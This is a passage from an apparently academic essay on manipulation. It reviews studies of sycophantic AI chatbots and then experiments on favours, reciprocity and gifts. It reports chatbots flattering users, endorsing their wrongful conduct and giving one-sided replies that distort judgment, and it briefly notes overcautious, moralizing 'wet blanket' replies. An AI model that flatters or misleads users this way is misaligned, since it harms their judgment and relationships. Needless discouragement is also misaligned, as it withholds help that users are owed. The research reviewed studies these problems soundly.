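The remaining possibility is that the purpose lies outside the model. If a hotel pays its receptionists entirely according to guests' ratings, the pay scheme will probably lead them to flatter guests, even if no manager has asked for it and each receptionist thinks he is just being friendly. Training can work in the same way, because it strengthens whatever replies win approval. A model may therefore flatter users because flattery earned high scores, whether or not anything in the model aims at being liked.

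Sycophantic replies don't show that developers want flattery. Li and colleagues write that the system strategically adapts to users' emotions to keep them engaged, but their experiment measured only the replies, so it provides no evidence about engagement or any company's motives. The public evidence about OpenAI suggests that it doesn't want flattery. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

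OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and calls the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". To be disingenuous is to know better than one lets on. Nothing in the statement shows that the model knew better, but OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong, and the company gave more weight to users' approval. That is closer to negligence than to a plan to manipulate, but a company can still be blamed for negligence. After April 2025, a developer that trained on users' approval without testing for sycophancy would have a much weaker excuse.

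The user need not settle the question of intent before complaining, though. The guest who wants to open a bakery can object to praise that she would have received for any plan, just as the consultant can object to the junior doctor's admiration.

### Might a gentler reply be tact?

People also put things differently when they are talking to the person concerned. A doctor may tell a colleague that a patient has ruined his liver by drinking, but say it much more kindly to the patient. If the models were doing the same, the gap that Li and colleagues found would be evidence of politeness.

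Their labels don't depend on tone, which rules out the simplest version of this defence. A reply that kindly told the juror they should have spoken up would still be labelled critical. Replies labelled as withholding judgment left it out entirely, as if the doctor had never mentioned the drinking.

Silence can also be tactful, as when someone has a terrible haircut. But someone who asks a forum whether they behaved badly has invited criticism, so withholding it is more like praising the dry cake after the guest has asked for an honest opinion. Tact is a stronger defence of silence when people merely share an unpopular opinion, and stronger still when they are lonely or distressed. A good friend might comfort the sad juror today and bring up the trial tomorrow. Li and colleagues examined single replies, so their results can't show whether a model would ever return to the subject.

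They also didn't ask people to respond to the same posts in both ways. Friends might hold back as much criticism as Llama does, or more. If so, the models' behaviour would be more normal but not necessarily adequate, since some people consult a chatbot because they suspect their friends are being kind.

Even when a chatbot's reply includes criticism, its wording can mislead users. The models used more hedges, such as "I think", when they disagreed with users, and more words like "definitely" when they agreed. If a model's confidence is the same in both judgments, users will be too confident in the favourable one. Li and colleagues recommend that developers train a model's empathy separately from its verdicts, so that it can adjust its tone without changing its verdict.

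Developers can also overcorrect. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, Anthropic says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. If a bakery plan has no figure for rent, for example, a chatbot should point out the omission without lecturing the plan's author on how many small businesses fail.

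One conversation in Anthropic's study of personal guidance comes closer to tact. Someone asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

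## What sycophantic replies do to the people who receive them

A chatbot's praise may influence people even when they know they haven't earned it. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people did a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Those in the flattery group knew that the praise didn't depend on what they had done, but they still felt better, rated their performance higher and thought more of the computer than people who got generic feedback. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise.

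Experience with computers doesn't seem to protect people from flattery. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes a later experiment in which only experienced users responded to a computer's flattery the way people respond to flattery from other people. These users also tended to believe the computer. Most people in an informal survey had expected experience to have the opposite effect.

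### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined how often chatbots side with users and how this affects users' judgment. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and recorded how often each model endorsed what the user had done or was considering. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, and the human rate was zero on 2,000 Reddit posts chosen because the community had judged their writers to be in the wrong. The models' average rate on those posts was 51 per cent.

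On 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models' average endorsement rate was 47 per cent. But these rates leave out replies that gave no explicit verdict. A typical model gave a verdict on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. That is still worrying in a product that people consult for advice.

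Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the writer's conduct or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. The sycophantic version of the model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

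The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's ratings, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with the other replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Likelihood of returning for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
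| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. In the live chat, people who received sycophantic replies felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends than the rest. The second figure is fairly uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from 0.22 to 0.75 points. In their letters to the other person, half of those in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

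People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and trusted the model's competence and integrity more. One possible cause of the effect on repair is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones, so the gap may come from endorsement making people feel more in the right, from disapproval making them feel less so, or from both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model for comparison. In one of their studies, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict, and sycophancy didn't make them blame the other person more or make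 them worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the gap.

### Neutral tone, disclosure and warnings

Neither a plainer style nor an honest label solved the problem in two experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In the first, they gave half of the participants replies in a warm, human-like tone and the other half replies in a neutral, machine-like one. In the second, they told participants that the reply came either from a person or from an AI system. Neither difference significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

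Participants rated the adviser about a point higher for integrity, and were more willing to go back to it, when they believed it was human rather than an AI system. But its replies influenced their judgment just as much when they believed it was an AI system.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested more explicit warnings. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a model that always took the user's side, and varied the banner above the chat. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Another banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw this warning trusted the model less and were less inclined to return, but the warning didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

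The warning's effects on perception and influence differed less than the paper's title suggests. The warning lowered the model's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08. The second change could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect of similar size. Either way, the warning did very little to improve people's judgment.

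### Compliments and changing sides

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated two parts of sycophancy, complimenting users and adopting their opinions. They had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Every version began with arguments for both sides. Once participants had given their opinion, two versions argued only for that opinion, while the other two continued to present both sides. In each pair, one version was warm and full of praise and the other was neutral and professional. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how authentic the chatbot seemed.

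| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. Twenty-six participants who got both compliments and agreement expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man who had talked to the neutral version that adopted his opinion thought it agreed because "I was making good points", not because of its programming.

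People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. Through its effect on perceived authenticity, adopting the user's opinion lowered trust when the chatbot paid compliments and raised it when the tone was neutral. But compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social being, and people felt less irritation and resistance when it adopted their opinion than when it kept presenting both sides. Both effects were associated with greater trust, so the experiment doesn't establish that obvious flattery lowers trust overall.

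Sun and Wang's study suggests that agreement is more convincing when the tone doesn't make it look like flattery. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on one measure in their first experiment, where sycophancy increased people's trust in the model's integrity less when the tone was warm. But the evidence is limited. Sun and Wang's interaction between tone and adaptation was small, and the chats covered one topic and lasted about six minutes. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for qualities such as encouragement and warmth, and the neutral versions 4.81.

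There is even less evidence that the quieter form changes minds. About 73 per cent of people kept or strengthened their original attitude when the neutral chatbot adopted their opinion, the highest share in any group. However, that figure includes people whose attitude stayed the same, and the experiment found no significant change in attitudes overall.

### Firmer opinions and higher self-ratings

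Sycophancy had clearer effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

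Other researchers found weaker effects. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with a chatbot, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The chatbot had instructions to put accuracy first, to agree gently or to agree strongly, or it had no instructions. People changed their opinion rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. The accurate version did seem to unsettle some people, as confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with it, against 3.6 per cent with the uninstructed model.

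Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people talk to each version, so they could have missed a moderate effect on opinions. There is stronger reason to question the finding about self-ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which people discussed personal problems. Those who talked to a sycophantic model didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person than those who talked to a neutral one. The inflated self-image may therefore be short-lived or depend on discussing politics.

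### Agreement that looks like objectivity

Whether any of this is manipulation depends partly on whether people notice it, and often they don't. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues report that people frequently called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that those who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more. Sycophantic replies therefore fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence better than much human flattery does.

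Fogg and Nass's participants knew that the praise was meaningless, and it still pleased them. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a compliment manipulates only users who don't know about sycophancy, even if those who do know come away with the same inflated opinion of themselves.

A warning is also less informative than it seems, because people can't tell from it whether the chatbot is wrongly agreeing with them now. The guest who wants to open a bakery can learn from a banner that chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong, but she may well conclude that her plan is one of the good ones. Sun and Wang's participant who credited his own good points reasoned in much this way.

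### Clearing both sides of the same quarrel

The evidence that sycophancy misleads people is strongest for the imagined conflicts. Reddit users had judged those writers to be in the wrong, so if they were good judges, participants who felt more in the right were probably further from the truth. In the live chat, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been blaming themselves too much, and the sycophantic model may have corrected them by luck.

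Naveed and Fain avoided the need for a judge by giving models 1,591 pairs of stories, each describing one conflict from opposite sides. The uninstructed model told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 25 per cent of the pairs. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 63 per cent, and the version told to put accuracy first in 19 per cent. Sometimes neither party is to blame, but the conflicts were the same each time, so the increase from 19 to 63 per cent must come from the models' instructions. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is also likely to give an affirming answer whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

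A reply can give a false picture even if every statement in it is true, like the one that praised the bakery's menu and ignored the missing rent. Rathje and colleagues attribute the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. If so, removing the compliments would make a chatbot less pleasant without making it less misleading.

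### Who gains from agreement

Companies can gain when people return to a chatbot that agrees with them, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy. The commercial interest is more direct when a shop's chatbot flatters customers. In an experiment with 167 people, *When Flattery Backfires* found that flattery made a brand's AI agent seem warmer but also less authentic. Both impressions affected people's attitude to the brand and their intention to buy, so flattery both helped and hurt the seller.

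A company can gain from returning users without exploiting them, just as a dentist gains when well-treated patients come back. The gain becomes suspect when the feature that brings users back also worsens their judgment, as sycophancy seems to have done in the imagined conflicts. That worse judgment may also harm someone else, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

The incentive may be more limited than Cheng and colleagues fear. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither sycophantic version earned significantly better ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust than the uninstructed model. But the uninstructed model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one test, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The version told to put accuracy first scored lower than the uninstructed model on all three ratings. A developer might therefore gain little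 by adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot, but could lose approval by removing the flattery it already has.

### What users would say on reflection

None of these experiments ran the most direct test of whether people endorse the influence on reflection. In that test, researchers would show participants both kinds of reply, explain how they had instructed the model, and then ask which reply participants wished they had received.

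The nearest evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they weren't more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some may simply have wanted understanding more than advice, which isn't irrational. But they chose after three turns with each model, without knowing that one would agree with almost anything.

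Warning people that a chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them slightly less likely to want to use it again. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But it is easier to value truthfulness in a survey than to enjoy hearing the truth about one's own behaviour.

### Comfort and candour

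A defender of agreeable chatbots can reply that people often need comfort more than correction. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic model rated it well above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, and rated the two about equally for practical information. Feeling understood is a real benefit for someone with nobody to talk to late at night.

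People also like replies that are kind, clear and correct, so liking a reply doesn't show that it was manipulative. Cheng and colleagues' findings on trust and preference would look much the same if the model had been right to take the user's side. They are worrying only when combined with evidence that its judgment was poor. Willingness to repair a relationship isn't always good either. Someone whose partner bullies her may need to hear that she has nothing to apologize for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of their paper that they deliberately asked participants about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so their results provide little evidence about cases like hers.

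People may also have disliked the more candid chatbots for good reasons, such as finding them curt. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the version that put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The accuracy-first version was instructed to be respectful, but Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to how the chatbot expressed it.

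These points justify warmth, but they don't justify endorsing whatever the user did. When Cheng and colleagues varied tone and verdict separately, the verdict affected people's judgment, but the tone made no significant difference. This supports Li and colleagues' advice to train a model's empathy separately from its verdicts. Sun and Wang's chatbot came close to separating them by complimenting users while continuing to present both sides. It scored 4.03 for authenticity, nearly as high as any version, and some participants said they appreciated having their views acknowledged and challenged in the same conversation.

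### After the first conversation

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of one short conversation. They can't show whether a participant who felt vindicated still felt that way the next morning, or whether a friend talked him out of it. The "dependence" in the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to how likely people said they were to return, and nobody observed whether they did. People might tire of constant agreement or learn to discount it.

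In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic model felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

Participants who used the sycophantic model also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who used the neutral model, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and the sycophantic model had no detectable effect on participants' intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues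 suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes human understanding seem inadequate. Lower satisfaction did go with a narrower gap between how well participants felt the model understood them and how well they felt other people did.

The trial probably shows sycophancy at its most influential, because the researchers chose topics in which people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. But it may also understate the effect, because the models, unlike many commercial chatbots now, had no memory of earlier conversations. The question of dependence remains partly open, because participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 conversations and the trial can't show how many would have come back without it.

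## Exchange: open bargains and favours that create a debt

Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. This was an open bargain, because participants knew what they had to do and what they would get for it. Many exchanges are less explicit. A colleague brings someone a coffee and an hour later asks her to check his report. Two neighbours lend each other tools for years without keeping count.

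People use the word "exchange" for three arrangements. In an open bargain, the influencer states the terms before either side does anything. In the second arrangement, the influencer does an unrequested favour without setting terms, then makes a request in the hope of getting something back. In a continuing relationship of give and take, people help each other as the need arises, without matching each favour to a particular return.

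The standard definition of exchange, as Mullaney gives it, makes the offer depend on the target's compliance, so it fits only the first arrangement well. Surveys of exchange may therefore miss the unrequested favour, the most suspect of the three.

### The norm of reciprocity

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner's classic 1960 account of reciprocity distinguished a pattern of exchange, in which each side's benefit depends on the other's, from a moral norm that people ought to return benefits. The pattern is enough to make a customer pay for bread, because the baker won't hand over the loaf otherwise. The norm matters when someone already has the benefit and could keep it without giving anything back.

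Hénaff, in *On the Norm of Reciprocity*, quotes the norm's two minimal demands, that people should help those who have helped them and should not injure those who have helped them. Gouldner hypothesized that this norm is a main component of moral codes everywhere. He cited Edvard Westermarck, who thought that people everywhere probably regard returning a benefit as a duty, at least in some circumstances.

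The norm of reciprocity is vague about what people owe and when. In a passage that Scholte (2011) quotes, Gouldner wrote that the recipient of a benefit must repay it "at some time". The return can also differ from the benefit in kind and size. This vagueness is useful because people are more willing to help first if they can expect some return eventually. For example, two farmers can start helping each other with the harvest without drawing up a contract.

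Gouldner also thought the norm could not apply with full force to children, old people or people with disabilities, presumably because they may be unable to repay.

### A Coke and some raffle tickets

The best-known experiment on favours is Dennis Regan's, from 1971. *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (Behaviour Change, 2015), a post on a University of Warwick psychology blog, describes it. Regan tested 81 male students at Stanford. Each waited with another student, secretly working for Regan, who answered a telephone either politely or with open hostility. The two then sat apart and rated paintings.

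During a break the other student left the room. In one version he came back with two Cokes and said he had bought one for the participant. In another he came back with nothing. In a third, the experimenter gave both of them a Coke, so Regan could check whether a free drink simply put people in a generous mood. Later the other student, who was selling raffle tickets to help fund a new gym for his old high school, passed the participant a note asking him to buy some.

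According to The Copywriter Club's *P2 2-3 Reciprocity*, the tickets cost 25 cents each and the prize was a Corvette. The seller said he would earn $50 if he sold the most. The table gives the average number of tickets and their cost at that price.

| What happened in the break | Tickets bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The other student brought a Coke | 1.73 | 43 cents |
| The experimenter brought a Coke | 1.08 | 27 cents |
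| Nobody brought anything | 0.92 | 23 cents |

A Coke from the other student raised sales by 0.81 tickets compared with no Coke, and by 0.65 compared with a Coke from the experimenter. Most of the increase therefore depended on who gave the drink.

The Copywriter Club adds that those who got a Coke almost always spent more than it was worth. That comparison is misleading, because even the men who received nothing spent, on average, more than twice the ten cents or so that a Coke cost in the late 1960s. The favour itself was still a good return on ten cents, bringing in about 20 cents extra, or 16 when compared with men who got their Coke from the experimenter.

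Liking doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants bought somewhat more tickets from the polite student than from the hostile one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Behaviour Change's *Have a chocolate, now please join us?* (2015) reports that his Coke roughly doubled sales whether he had been polite or hostile. Regan concluded that people buy because they feel obligated.

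Later research has complicated this conclusion. *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (Shaw, 2008) lists several experiments in which a favour increased compliance. One of them, reported in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999), involved 166 undergraduates. But Shaw also cites a 2003 study by Ryan Goei and colleagues that found liking to be the stronger cause. Neither Regan nor Goei had varied liking and obligation independently, so Shaw tried to do so.

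In her experiments, someone sorting books stopped to show a student the way to a room and, as they walked, asked the student to come back afterwards and help with the books. In the first experiment, the book sorter then bumped into a passer-by and either apologized warmly, swore or said nothing. The odds that the student came back to help were 4.5 times as high after the apology as after silence. Swearing didn't clearly reduce the odds, perhaps because some students found it funny. In the second experiment, the book sorter either made the favour seem smaller by calling the walk a welcome break, or made it seem larger by saying that showing people the way had ruined the day's work.

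After a third experiment, Shaw concluded that if people dislike the giver, no amount of obligation will make them comply. That is too strong, given Regan's result with the hostile student and the small samples in Shaw's first two experiments (60 participants each). The disagreement matters morally because a favour that works through liking is close to ordinary ingratiation, while one that works through obligation can influence people who would rather have nothing to do with the giver.

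### Concessions that invite concessions

An influencer can also make someone feel indebted without giving them anything. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had assistants ask 72 Arizona State University students to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains that some students were first asked to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years. After refusing, they agreed to the zoo trip much more often than students who were asked only about the trip.

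Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Cialdini proposed that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return. But someone who never expected a yes to the large request gives up nothing by withdrawing it. If Cialdini's explanation is right, the students made a real concession in return for an empty one, and may have misjudged how accommodating the requester was.

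Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the 1975 experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and found similar rates of agreement. People who had turned down the extreme request agreed to the smaller one more often than people who heard only the smaller one or who heard another small request first. Since that last group also heard two requests, it is less likely that being asked twice had simply worn people down. The entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists no other replication.

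Across studies, the door-in-the-face effect is real but small. An older meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of .15 at best, when the request served a social good and the second request soon followed the first. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of .14 with what people agreed to do and .08 with what they did. If half of all people say yes overall, a correlation of .14 means that 57 per cent agree when the technique is used and 43 per cent when it isn't. For .08, the figures are 54 and 46 per cent. Some of the technique's apparent success may therefore be promises that people don't keep.

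The technique can also backfire. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes experiments with 710 people in which those who thought more abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to a small request after refusing an extreme one. Most people in both groups agreed when they heard only the small request.

Genschow and colleagues take their results to support the reciprocity explanation, but the restriction to good causes also suggests another. A student who has just refused to help young delinquents may agree to the zoo trip to prove that she isn't heartless. She would then be responding to the cause rather than repaying the person who asked.

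### How a favour influences without giving a reason

Regan's experiment shows how an unrequested favour can get someone to comply without giving him any reason to think the request is a good one:

1. The participant can't easily decline the Coke. The other student has already bought it, so refusing would waste it and seem rude. Cialdini cites the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who thought that gift customs include an obligation to receive as well as obligations to give and to repay.
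2. The two haven't agreed on any repayment. The participant doesn't know that a request is coming, and the norm of reciprocity doesn't tell him how much he owes or when. The giver can settle both by asking for something.
3. When the request comes, refusing feels like ingratitude. The participant now has to decide what kind of person he would be if he drank the Coke and said no, as well as whether he wants a ticket.
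4. Buying tickets relieves the discomfort. Shaw describes obligation as a motive that arises from an uncomfortable feeling of indebtedness.

None of this is information about the raffle. The Coke doesn't make the gym a better cause or improve his chance of winning the Corvette.

The other student could instead have offered an open bargain of equal value by saying, before he left the room, that he was getting a Coke and would bring one back for ten cents. The participant could have said no without offending anyone. If he had said yes, he would have paid his ten cents and owed nothing, and he could have considered the raffle separately an hour later.

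The student could instead have openly proposed the exchange that his favour produced on average, a ten-cent Coke for about 20 cents' worth of extra tickets. Some participants might have accepted, since the tickets supported a school and might win a car. But anyone who mainly wanted a drink would have noticed that he could get one for half the price. Because the student presented the Coke as a favour, he never had to state these terms or defend them.

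Survey researchers have compared gifts with bargains more directly. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* cites a finding that money enclosed with a questionnaire raised the response rate by nearly 20 percentage points, while the same sum promised for completing it did not. Obligation probably explains part of the difference, but cash in an envelope also attracts attention, and people may doubt that a promised payment will arrive.

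Philosophers have not settled whether favours of this kind are manipulative. The Winter 2023 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy included a small favour among Irving's ten tactics, which he does for Tonya before his request so that she feels obligated to comply. The March 2026 revision of the entry replaced this tactic with continual nagging. The change alone doesn't show that favours are innocent, and both versions warn that whether a listed tactic is manipulative may depend on details. If Irving brings Tonya soup because she is ill and later asks for a lift, few people would object. If he brings it only because he needs a lift, he misleads her about why he came, much as the flatterer misleads the analyst about why he praised her report.

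### When a debt is a good reason

It is reasonable to feel obligated after receiving a favour. Suppose a man's neighbour drives him to hospital at three in the morning, and six months later asks him to help move a piano. Her earlier help gives him a reason to say yes, even though the two favours are unrelated. If he answered that they had never agreed on repayment, he would have misunderstood what neighbours are to each other. Cicero thought that no duty was more indispensable than returning a kindness. Gouldner's point about going first gives the duty a practical basis, since fewer people would help strangers if nobody felt bound to return help.

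Reminding someone of a real debt can therefore be honest persuasion. Even Regan's participant has some reason to return the other student's favour, such as by buying the next round of drinks, but the reason is weak because the favour was small and he hadn't asked for it. If he feels that he must buy several tickets, his sense of debt is out of proportion to the favour, which is the kind of faulty emotion that Noggle's trickery account describes.

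A colleague's help in a crisis creates a more substantial debt. Suppose a nurse covers a colleague's shift while his son is in hospital. Eight months later she reminds him of this and asks him to work Christmas Eve for her. He may feel uncomfortable about refusing, but the discomfort is warranted because he needed her help and she gave up her own time to provide it. It would be different if she reminded him of that shift to get him to sign a drug count he hadn't checked. She would be using his discomfort to get him to falsify a record, which owing her a shift doesn't justify. She could also misuse the debt by bringing it up every month after he has returned the favour, which he can't easily prove he has done because they never agreed on what he would owe.

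The nurse may have hoped that he would return the favour. That hope doesn't spoil her help, since a system of mutual help depends on it. People also seem to repay help without examining the motive closely. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, describe a modified trust game, an experiment in which one player gives money to another, who may be able to give some back. When the first player had good reason to expect a return, the gift looked more selfish, but this didn't affect how the second player responded. Repaying favours without questioning the motive makes cooperation easier, but it also means that a favour done to manipulate someone can work as well as one done out of friendship.

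A free sample is part information and part favour. A shopper who tastes a piece of cheese learns whether she likes it, which gives her a good reason to buy it or not. Behaviour Change gives the example of student societies handing out chocolates at university fairs. A chocolate doesn't help a student judge whether she would enjoy the board game society, but everybody knows why it is being offered, and she wrongs nobody by taking one and walking on. She would have more reason to complain if a member of the society followed her across the hall and reminded her of the chocolate.

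Free gifts also raise money for charities. Malmendier and Schmidt report that when Armin Falk worked with a charity to send letters to 10,000 potential donors, a small gift in the envelope increased the frequency of donations by 17 per cent and a large one by 75 per cent. Cialdini reports that unsolicited address labels raised the response to a charity's mailing from 18 to 35 per cent. The recipients can throw the gift away in private, which makes refusal much easier than it was for Regan's participant. If they donate out of a vague sense of debt to a cause they would support anyway, they have little to complain about. They have more reason to complain if the charity is a bad one, because the gift has then distracted them from asking what it does with their money.

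### An open offer to someone desperate

Stating the terms openly doesn't always make an exchange fair. Suppose a flood has cut off a farm, and the only neighbour with a boat offers to take the family to safety if they sign over their herd. The family fully understands the offer, and it doesn't depend on a hidden purpose or a sense of debt. But the exchange is still unfair, because they will drown if they refuse.

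The neighbour ought to rescue the family because he can do so easily, even though he didn't cause the flood and his offer leaves them better off than if he had stayed at home. He could fairly ask them to pay for the fuel, but he is charging a ruinous price for something he already owes them. On most of the accounts above, this is exploitation rather than manipulation, since he doesn't mislead them and signing over the herd is the right decision for them.

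Need also affects how much debt a favour creates. Suppose the neighbour rescues the family for nothing, and a month later asks them to support him in a dispute over water rights. They have kept their herd, but it is hard to say what would be too much to ask of people whose lives he has saved. If he had charged them for the fuel, they might find it easier to support whichever side was right. Gouldner's limits on the norm suggest that people who had no choice about accepting help, and have little to repay it with, shouldn't owe an unlimited return. A rescuer who insists on one is taking advantage of their gratitude.

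### Debts that someone else pays

A bribe, such as the developer's payment to the planning officer, can be an open bargain that harms the public. In laboratory bribery games by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, which Malmendier and Schmidt summarize, repeated dealings between the same two people could sustain bribery, but rotating staff and the risk of penalties reduced it.

Gifts without stated terms are harder to police, because there may be no deal to discover. Malmendier and Schmidt tested experimentally whether such gifts still influence decisions when the recipient has nothing further to gain. The participants were 740 undergraduates in Munich (American Economic Association, *You owe me*, 2017).

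In each round, a decision maker chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payouts, and the decision maker earned a fixed wage whichever she chose. Before she decided, one producer could give her a small sum of money, which she couldn't refuse. The producers didn't yet know how good their products would be, so she couldn't infer quality from the gift. The players were anonymous and changed partners every round, and in the main version neither the client nor the producers learned which product she had picked.

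When gifts weren't possible, decision makers chose their clients' preferred product 92 per cent of the time. After a gift, they picked the giver's product about twice as often as without one. Even when that product was plainly worse, almost half chose it, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when there were no gifts. They favoured the giver even though they knew what the gift was for. When a producer could have given a gift but didn't, decision makers chose its product less than 60 per cent of the time even when it was better, compared with more than 90 per cent when gifts weren't possible.

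In another version, the decision makers bought for themselves. The gift then had a smaller effect, and none when the giver's product was much worse. This weakens the defence that these choices repaid a debt. Participants apparently felt indebted enough to repay the giver with a client's money, but not enough to make a large sacrifice of their own. A sense of obligation may be a good reason to give up something of one's own, but it doesn't entitle anyone to give away what belongs to somebody else.

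Letting clients see whether the producer had made a gift and what the decision maker then chose did little to change her behaviour. Small gifts also influenced decisions, with decision makers favouring the giver in 68 per cent of cases after the ordinary gift and in 50 per cent after one three times as large. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that people expected the larger gift and so felt less grateful for it. Falk's larger gift raised donations more than his small one, so the weaker effect of larger gifts may not hold everywhere. Malmendier and Schmidt warned in the 2017 version of their paper that disclosure rules and size limits may be ineffective.

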